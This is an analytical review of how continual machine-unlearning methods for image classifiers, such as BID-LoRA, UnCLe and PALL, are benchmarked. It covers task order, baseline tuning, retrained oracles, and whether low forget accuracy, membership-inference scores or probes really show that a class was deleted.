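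These results concern learning, and an order that makes learning easier might make deletion harder. If the arriving classes resemble the leaving ones, the model can reuse its old features, but learning the new classes may then restore what the deletion was meant to remove. Adhikari and colleagues gave this explanation for the return of deleted tasks in their runs. In the BID-LoRA window, the group that leaves at each step is three places away from the group that arrives. The score above compares only neighbouring groups, so a designer would also need to vary the similarity between groups three places apart.

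Average accuracy can hide part of the effect. *Benchmarking Sensitivity of Continual Graph Learning for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2024) reports testing each method on 100 class orders. A method that handled different task orders well could still do badly on particular classes. In the office system, this would mean that the door kept rejecting one employee while average accuracy stayed high.

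### Buffer size and the starting model

Rachapudi and colleagues varied the amount of retain data for BID-LoRA, with these accuracies:

| Share of retain data | Retain | New | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.00 | 81.74 | 72.58 |
| 50% | 70.00 | 71.05 | 70.35 |
| 30% | 66.00 | 79.11 | 70.37 |
| 10% | 65.00 | 79.96 | 69.98 |

Cutting the data tenfold lowers retain accuracy by only three points, which is encouraging for BID-LoRA. But accuracy on new classes falls by more than ten points when the data are halved, then recovers by eight when they are cut further. There is no obvious reason for the buffer to have this effect, so random variation may be larger than the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

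The experiment also leaves out the competing methods. UnCLe stores no images and would gain nothing from a larger buffer, but a replay-based method might gain a lot. The 10% setting could therefore favour BID-LoRA over some competitors and put it at a disadvantage against others.

Buffer sizes are also hard to compare across papers. Huang and colleagues store 5,000 images in all their tests. If those were spread evenly over every class, there would be 500 images per class for CIFAR-10 but 25 for TinyImageNet.

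Replay can also reduce the effect of task order. *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022) tested models that answer questions about images on five task orders. Final accuracy varied by more than 15% across orders with plain fine-tuning, about 10% with EWC, and less with replay. A test that allows a large replay buffer may therefore understate how sensitive methods are to order when they store little or no data.

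The starting model matters too. EASE and RanPAC, whose accuracy hardly changed over the 90 orders, both start with a pretrained network. But so does L2P, and its accuracy varied by more than 20 points, so pretraining alone doesn't make accuracy stable across orders.

Pretraining can also make a deletion test harder to interpret. For TinyImageNet, Huang and colleagues used Swin-T, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. TinyImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, so the network had probably seen most of the classes before the sequence began. If the oracle started from the same weights, it had seen them too, so closeness to the oracle can't show that the model lost everything it knew about a class.

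The size of the network can change which method ranks higher. Adhikari and colleagues ran their first CIFAR-100 sequence with both ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18. SSD had higher retain accuracy than SCRUB with ResNet-50 (43.27% to 29.45%), but SCRUB led with ResNet-18 (53.39% to 47.31%).

### Adapting and tuning the competitors

Researchers often have to modify a competing method before it can run in their test, as with UnCLe and the pretrained model in the sliding-window test. Rachapudi and colleagues give no tuning details for any of their five baselines. They also write that UG-CLU has only been validated on models trained from scratch, but the Swin-T experiments contradict this.

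UnCLe's own tuning results show how much this could matter. One setting, $\beta$, controls how strongly the hypernetwork resists changes to the weights it generates for earlier tasks. Adhikari and colleagues tried four values and measured average accuracy:

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.58 | 34.33 |
| 0.1 | 72.16 | 35.74 |
| 0.01 | 52.62 | 53.70 |
| 0.001 | 15.72 | 48.49 |

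Using the best value for CIFAR-100 on TinyImageNet would lose 18 points, and using the best value for TinyImageNet on CIFAR-100 would lose almost 20. BID-LoRA's average lead over UnCLe in the sliding-window test on CIFAR-100 was 1.36 points. Without a record of the tuning, a reader can't tell whether that gap comes from the methods or the settings.

A method built only for deletion must be paired with a learning method, and the choice of learning method can change its results. Adhikari and colleagues paired JiT with DER++ for their main comparison, then tried it with a hypernetwork. In the first CIFAR-100 sequence, JiT barely deleted with DER++, leaving accuracy on the deleted tasks at 43.93%. It deleted fairly well with the hypernetwork, which cut that accuracy to 16.97%, but retain accuracy fell moderately, from 65.94% to 60.79%.

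Huang and colleagues chose partners more systematically, by closeness to the oracle. This is much fairer than giving every method the same arbitrary partner. But they measured closeness by KL divergence, which is also one of the scores in the final comparison, so the selection gives these pairs an advantage on that score. UG-CLU's lead on it is more convincing because it comes despite this advantage.

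The same selection may hurt the pairs elsewhere. With its chosen partner, L2UL still had 24.80% accuracy on deleted TinyImageNet classes, and a different partner might have deleted better while matching the oracle less closely overall. A company choosing a method couldn't select partners this way, because doing so requires a retrained oracle.

### When a method beats the oracle

In Rachapudi and colleagues' comparison with standard LoRA, BID-LoRA reached an overall accuracy of 80.05%. This is higher than all six oracle accuracies in their main CIFAR-100 results (75.60% to 79.16%), although they call the oracle the "theoretical and practical upper bound". The LoRA comparison ran for 20 epochs and had no oracle of its own, so a difference in training or in the choice of classes could explain the result.

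Chance could also explain it. The retain accuracies in this comparison, and in the experiments on adapter rank and escape distance, are all multiples of 1/140 after rounding, as they would be if they came from 140 test images, seven for each of the 20 retain classes. With that many images, the overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and BID-LoRA beat the best oracle by only 0.89 points. Its lead over standard LoRA on the retain classes (77.14% to 74.29%) would be four images.

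Adhikari and colleagues' results show a more fundamental reason why retraining isn't always a ceiling. After each deletion request, one of their reference methods continues training the existing model on all the data for the remaining tasks. On CIFAR-100, this fine-tuning scored 72.43%, 73.45% and 72.01% on the remaining tasks in the three sequences, while retraining from scratch scored 62.91%, 67.42% and 62.47%. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 60.08% and retraining scored 51.86%.

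Fine-tuning starts with features learned from all the earlier tasks, including those it should delete, and trains for longer in total. It also fails to delete, with 55% to 59% accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-100 tasks. Retraining therefore shows roughly how a model should behave after proper deletion, but other methods can exceed its accuracy on the remaining tasks. In the first sequence, SalUn also beat retraining on the remaining tasks by 3.65 points, while keeping 44.89% accuracy on the deleted ones.

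How researchers retrain matters too. After each deletion, Adhikari and colleagues also trained a new hypernetwork on the remaining tasks, one at a time. It reached only 23.81% in the first CIFAR-100 sequence. UnCLe reached 62.65%, which is almost level with ordinary retraining but nearly 39 points above the new hypernetwork.

Models with different training histories may not share one correct reference model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that language models trained on the same stages in different orders behave differently after gradient ascent on the same forget data. A method that uses only the forget data and ignores the training history can't make all of these models match a single retrained model.

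The sliding-window oracle learns all 30 classes together, while by the later steps BID-LoRA has learned them in three groups of ten. Part of BID-LoRA's gap to the oracle may therefore come from this gradual learning rather than from deletion. A second reference model could start from scratch and learn only the current window's classes, in the same three groups. The gap between BID-LoRA and this reference would give a better estimate of how much the earlier classes and deletions reduce performance.

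### One protocol or several

The main argument for a fixed protocol is that if everyone uses the same classes in the same order, a new paper can compare its results with published ones without rerunning every method. In class-incremental learning, many researchers use the random CIFAR-100 class order from the code of a method called iCaRL, which sets the random seed to 1993. A fixed order also prevents researchers from trying several orders and reporting the one that favors their method.

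But a field can gradually adapt its methods to one order. Researchers could keep most of the comparability by agreeing on several fixed orders, including some deliberately hard ones, and running each method several times on each. This requires more training, since every new class order needs its own starting model and six new oracles. Five orders with three runs each would mean 15 full sequences per method. Adhikari and colleagues already ran nine per dataset, using three request sequences and three random seeds.

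The number of orders needed depends on the question. A theorem in *The Lie of the Average* asks for about 20,000 random orders of 100 classes to estimate a method's average accuracy to within ten points with 95% confidence. That is far more than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, guarantees the same precision when the number of orders $L$ satisfies

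$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.1^2} \approx 184.4,$$

so 185 orders are enough. Even this allows for accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%, and a method whose accuracy varies less would need fewer. Finding the worst case is harder, because three random orders have a 73% chance of missing the worst tenth entirely.

Researchers can rank two methods by running both on the same orders and averaging the differences, which cancels any difficulty that affects both equally. If the gap between BID-LoRA and UnCLe varied from order to order with a standard deviation of three points, researchers would need about 19 orders to distinguish an average lead of 1.36 points from chance.

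## Does low accuracy on a forgotten class mean it was deleted?

A model can score zero on a class and work well on everything else, yet still contain nearly all it learned about that class. So although every method in the six-step test on CIFAR-100 had a forget accuracy below 2.5%, this alone doesn't show that deletion succeeded.

### How a class can score zero

A typical classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, then gives each class $c$ a score

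$$z_c = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

and picks the class with the highest score. The simplest way to fake a deletion is to suppress the output. If somebody lowers $b_c$ by a thousand for an employee who has left, the model will never name that person again. The features and the weights $w_c$ haven't changed, so raising one number brings the recognition back.

A model can also score low because it no longer uses information that its weights still hold. One version of Adhikari and colleagues' hypernetwork deletes a task only by replacing its code with a random one. The weights don't change, so putting the old code back would restore the task at once. Even so, accuracy on the deleted tasks ended at 15.54% on TinyImageNet, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The same method left accuracy at 80.91% on 5-Tasks, so the low TinyImageNet score was partly luck.

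*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* reports a similar case with WSN, a method that gives each task its own subset of a network's weights and records the subset in a mask. To delete a task, the researchers discarded only its mask. Accuracy on the deleted TinyImageNet tasks was 15.16%, even though the weights trained on them were still in the network.

Finally, learning other classes can lower accuracy on a class as a side effect. For a training image of some other class, the derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$, the probability that the model gives to class $c$. This is always positive, so every such image pushes $z_c$ down. Once class $c$ has left the training data, $z_c$ therefore keeps being pushed down, even if nobody tries to delete the class. Training may also change the features, and then some of the knowledge really is lost. But how much is lost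 depends on what the model learns next, and this loss makes the deletion method look more effective than it is. The effect is hardest to spot when forgetting and learning share a step, as in the BID-LoRA test, because nobody can measure accuracy between the two.

### Running the test without a deletion method

A control run without any deletion technique can measure this side effect. Three papers include controls of this kind, with these accuracies:

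| Control | Test | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and fine-tuning (Huang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, whole tasks | 87.93 | 10.04 |
| | CIFAR-10, classes, order 1 | 89.01 | 20.20 |
| | CIFAR-10, classes, order 2 | 92.64 | 17.26 |
| | TinyImageNet, classes, order 1 | 72.55 | 21.60 |
| | TinyImageNet, classes, order 2 | 72.42 | 40.80 |
| Hypernetwork, natural forgetting (Adhikari and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 60.52 | 62.84 |
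| | TinyImageNet | 57.53 | 54.31 |
| Training on one task after another (*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*) | CIFAR-100 | 35.35 | 40.07 |
| | TinyImageNet | 19.41 | 21.42 |

In Huang and colleagues' runs, continued training on the remaining data alone lowered accuracy on the deleted classes to between 10% and 41%. These are the highest values after the deletion request, so the final ones may have been lower. If accuracy on the deleted classes started near that of the kept classes, ordinary training caused at least half of the drop in most of these runs, and a deletion method that reaches 0% accounts for only the rest.

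By contrast, the hypernetwork of Adhikari and colleagues relied on later learning to erase deleted tasks. On CIFAR-100, it ended up performing slightly better on those tasks than on the ones it was supposed to keep. Plain sequential training, which has no replay, reduced performance on kept and deleted tasks about equally.

The type of test probably explains much of the contrast. In Huang and colleagues' class-incremental test, a class missing from the training data competes with classes the model is still being trained on. The other two tests are task-incremental, so the model can't predict a class from a newer task in place of the missing one. The hypernetwork also generates separate weights for each task, which further limits interference.

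The sliding-window test has shared outputs, a replay buffer and new classes at every step, so it resembles the setting in which the most forgetting occurred without being induced. The missing control would be easy to add, because BID-LoRA already handles learning-only requests by leaving out the forgetting loss. Running all six steps that way, with the departing classes removed from the buffer as usual, would measure forget accuracy without the forgetting loss.

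### Switching off BID-LoRA's forget adapter

Rachapudi and colleagues ran one experiment to examine what produced the forget accuracy. They trained the three adapters for 15 epochs, put the original output layer back, and switched off one adapter at a time.

| Adapters in use | Forget | Retain | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 73.64 | 82.27 | 0.00 |
| All three | 0.00 | 84.09 | 56.82 |
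| Retain and new only | 70.45 | 82.73 | 51.82 |
| Forget and new only | 0.00 | 0.23 | 64.55 |
| Forget and retain only | 0.00 | 84.09 | 0.00 |

With all three adapters on, forget accuracy is zero even with the original output layer. BID-LoRA therefore changes the features that reach that layer, rather than only suppressing its outputs.

With the forget adapter off, forget accuracy returns to 70.45%, only 3.19 points below its original value. (The figures fit a test set of 220 forget images, in which case the difference is seven images.) BID-LoRA freezes the underlying weights during training, so they were bound to keep the old knowledge. But the retain and new adapters were still on, so learning the new classes had barely damaged the features of the old ones. This result doesn't replace the missing control, because restoring the output layer hides any competition between outputs, and the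 experiment covers a single step.

With the retain adapter off, accuracy on the retain classes drops to 0.23%. The forget and new adapters together therefore disrupt nearly everything the model had learned, and the forgetting is selective only because the retain adapter repairs the retain classes. An adapter of similar size, trained on some photographs of the people who left, might repair their classes too.

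Rachapudi and colleagues write that moving all the forget classes to one escape point creates "irreversible information loss". This would be true of the final embeddings if every forget image had exactly the same one, because no later calculation could then tell the classes apart. But training only brings the images close to the point. If three classes ended up 0.01 units from it in different directions, with even less spread within each class, a simple classifier could still separate them perfectly by magnifying the differences. In the paper's plot of class centres, one of three forget classes lines up almost perfectly with the escape direction, while the other two move substantially towards it but align less closely.

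The claim is also about the embeddings, but deletion requires removing the knowledge from the weights. Because BID-LoRA merges its adapters after training, the finished model has no forget adapter to switch off, which makes recovery harder for an outsider. But merging is addition, so the merged model computes exactly what the model with separate adapters did. Anyone who still has the forget adapter can subtract it to undo the forgetting, or they can use the previous checkpoint if they have that. A company would have to destroy both to prevent this kind of recovery.

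Someone with only the merged weights would have to find the missing correction, but this is a smaller search than one over all the weights because the forget adapter in the main experiments has rank 4. A rank-4 change to a 192 by 192 weight matrix has $4 \times (192 + 192) = 1{,}536$ adjustable numbers, compared with 36,864 for the whole matrix. It is not known whether a handful of photographs would be enough to find the correction.

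The output layer may also retain information about a forgotten class. As the formulas stand, the forgetting loss depends only on the embeddings, so it can't change the output weights $w_c$ of the forget classes, and BID-LoRA prevents the other two losses from changing them. Each departed person's output weights would therefore stay in the model unless somebody removes them. A company should want them removed, because they point roughly towards the features that identified the person.

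### What membership inference can miss

BID-LoRA's membership inference scores lie between 0.50 and 0.57 on both datasets, and Rachapudi and colleagues take this closeness to chance as evidence of privacy protection. Adhikari and colleagues report similar scores for nearly every method they tested, including some that clearly hadn't deleted anything. In these results from versions of their hypernetwork, both columns are percentages:

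| Deletion method | Dataset | Accuracy on deleted tasks | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull generated weights towards zero | Permuted-MNIST | 94.99 | 49.10 |
| Replace the task's code | 5-Tasks | 80.91 | 50.25 |
| Replace the task's code | Permuted-MNIST | 61.79 | 49.11 |
| UnCLe | Permuted-MNIST | 10.00 | 50.00 |

They explain the similar scores by saying that each task has separate outputs and that deleting a task scrambles them, so the attacker sees noise whichever method is used. This could be true of UnCLe, but not of a model that still classifies 95% of the deleted digits correctly.

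A more general explanation is that the attack asks a different question. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of the model's outputs on images from its training data, and $P_{\text{out}}$ the distribution on unseen images of the same classes. If the attacker sees equal numbers of both, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{in}}, P_{\text{out}})\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A model that has learned digits well treats old and new digits alike, so the distance is close to zero and the attack fails. In the office, a system that recognised a former employee in every photograph, old or new, would get a perfect privacy score.

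The attack that Huang and colleagues use, a small classifier trained to separate the remaining training data from test data, sometimes adds information beyond accuracy. After whole-task deletion on CIFAR-10, SCRUB and SalUn both had 0% accuracy on the deleted classes, but the attack flagged 6.40% of the images from those classes as training data for SCRUB and none for SalUn.

Other results are harder to interpret. In the first TinyImageNet order, the control with no deletion method had 21.60% accuracy on the deleted classes, and the attack flagged 99.92% of their images as training data. This score counts only correct detections, so an attack that flagged every image would get 100%. Without the share of unseen images that the same attack flags by mistake, we can't tell how much of the 99.92% reflects an ability to distinguish training data from unseen images.

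### Looking at the features

All these measures use only the model's final outputs. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, argue that relying on outputs, especially in small tests, can give a false sense of security. They instead examine the model's internal representations in larger tests.

The most direct check of this kind is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, collects its features for images of the deleted classes, and trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy means the features still separate those classes. The probe doesn't use the model's own output layer, so a lowered $b_c$ would not affect its accuracy. For BID-LoRA, probing several layers would make sense, since the escape loss acts on the final embeddings and earlier layers may have changed less.

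The target for a probe isn't chance, though. A network that has never seen a chair can still have learned edges, legs and flat surfaces, and a probe could use these to recognise chairs. The right comparison is a probe on the retrained model. If $P_0$ is probe accuracy before deletion, $P_u$ after it and $P_*$ on the retrained model, a simple measure of what is left is

$$\frac{P_u - P_*}{P_0 - P_*}.$$

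If the probe scores 90% before deletion, 84% after it and 60% on the retrained model, the result is (84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.8, so most of the knowledge specific to the class is still there. If the test instead required the probe's accuracy to fall to chance, even the retrained model would fail, although it was never trained on the class.

Experimenters can also compare two networks' features directly. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features that two networks give to the same images, with one row per image and the average subtracted from each column. A common measure of similarity, linear centred kernel alignment, is

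$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The similarity score equals 1 if the two sets of features match up to a rotation and a change of scale, which makes it useful for testing escape unlearning. If the forget adapter only shifted and shrank the features of the forget images as a group, their similarity to the original features would still be 1, even with forget accuracy at zero.

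Kim and colleagues also propose a harder scenario, in which the forget classes resemble the classes of a later task. A model passes only if its features are far from the original model's. This is sensible because a model that has forgotten several breeds of dog shouldn't still be unusually good at recognizing other breeds. But distance can't be the only goal, since a retrained model may share many features with the original, and too much distance could mean that the method has damaged the network.

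Relearning time is the check closest to a real attack. The experimenter copies the model, trains the copy on a few images of a deleted class, and counts the updates it needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. If the retrained model needs 200 updates and the unlearned one needs 20, the knowledge was still there in some form. Kodama and colleagues showed that erased knowledge in tiny networks could return even without such images. However, a model with $b_c = -1000$ might relearn slowly even though all its features are intact, so it's safer to use a probe as well.

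The sliding-window test suits these checks because each step already has an oracle to compare with. The experimenter could run them on a copy of the model after each step, without affecting the rest of the sequence. Rachapudi and colleagues report none of these checks, though their adapter-removal test is the most similar.

### Deleting weights instead of testing for traces

Another approach is to make deletion certain by design, as CLPU-DER++ does by discarding a task's separate network. In the six-step results, however, CLPU-DER++ has forget accuracies of up to 0.87% on CIFAR-100, although a system that had discarded the network for those classes should be unable to predict them. The tested version may have kept some outputs for deleted classes, or may not have isolated every group of classes.

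The usual objection to separate networks is storage. Storage grows linearly, with one network for each task that remains, although Rachapudi and colleagues call the growth exponential. In a sliding window it doesn't grow at all, since three groups of ten classes need three networks at both the first step and the hundredth.

PALL, the method proposed in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, fits all tasks into one network. Each task gets a mask that selects a small share of the weights. These can include weights that no other task uses, which PALL trains, and weights from earlier tasks, which it reuses without changing. After each task, PALL resets all unused weights to random values so that no trace of the training stays in them. To delete a task, it resets the weights trained on that task. If later tasks reused any of these, PALL briefly retrains them on a replay buffer. On average, this affected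 1% to 4% of the network, and a deletion took one to three seconds.

The researchers describe the result as exact unlearning, but this seems too strong when tasks have borrowed weights. Suppose task 2 borrows from task 1. When PALL deletes task 1, it doesn't reset task 2's own weights, which were trained to work alongside the borrowed ones. The buffer also stores the network's earlier outputs for task 2, which depended on task 1's weights. Some indirect influence of task 1 therefore survives. The guarantee holds if the deleted task was the most recent one, but a sliding window always removes the oldest group first, after the others have had a chance to borrow from it.

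Avoiding the problem needn't reduce accuracy much. In a test with 100 two-class tasks from TinyImageNet and three deletions, PALL reached 86.11% accuracy on the remaining tasks, while a version of the same total size with no borrowing reached 83.75%.

Methods like these remove the need to test whether deleted knowledge comes back, so a long sequence mostly measures how much accuracy the design loses and how much storage it uses. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining tasks after the model has learned all 100. Guessing would score 50%.

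| Method | 3 deletions | 10 deletions | 20 deletions | 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 86.80 | 86.53 | 86.71 | 86.93 |
| PALL, 1% of weights per task | 85.89 | 85.18 | 84.21 | 81.36 |
| PALL, 2.5% of weights per task | 86.11 | 85.52 | 84.29 | 79.77 |
| PALL, 5% of weights per task | 85.80 | 85.04 | 84.00 | 77.96 |

Separate networks keep their accuracy on the remaining tasks no matter how many tasks are deleted. With PALL, each deletion lowers accuracy on the other tasks by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on average, but these losses add up. The version with the largest subsets does worst after 50 deletions, probably because its tasks borrow the most from other tasks. However, PALL needs at most 89.53 MB for all 100 tasks, compared with 2,063 MB for separate networks. It also needs a buffer of 1,000 training images, which separate networks don't.

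Neither design could currently run the office door, because both need the task label for each photograph to choose the right network or mask. The researchers suggest adding a component to PALL that identifies the task first. That component would have to learn from photographs of the same employees, so it would also need a way to forget them.
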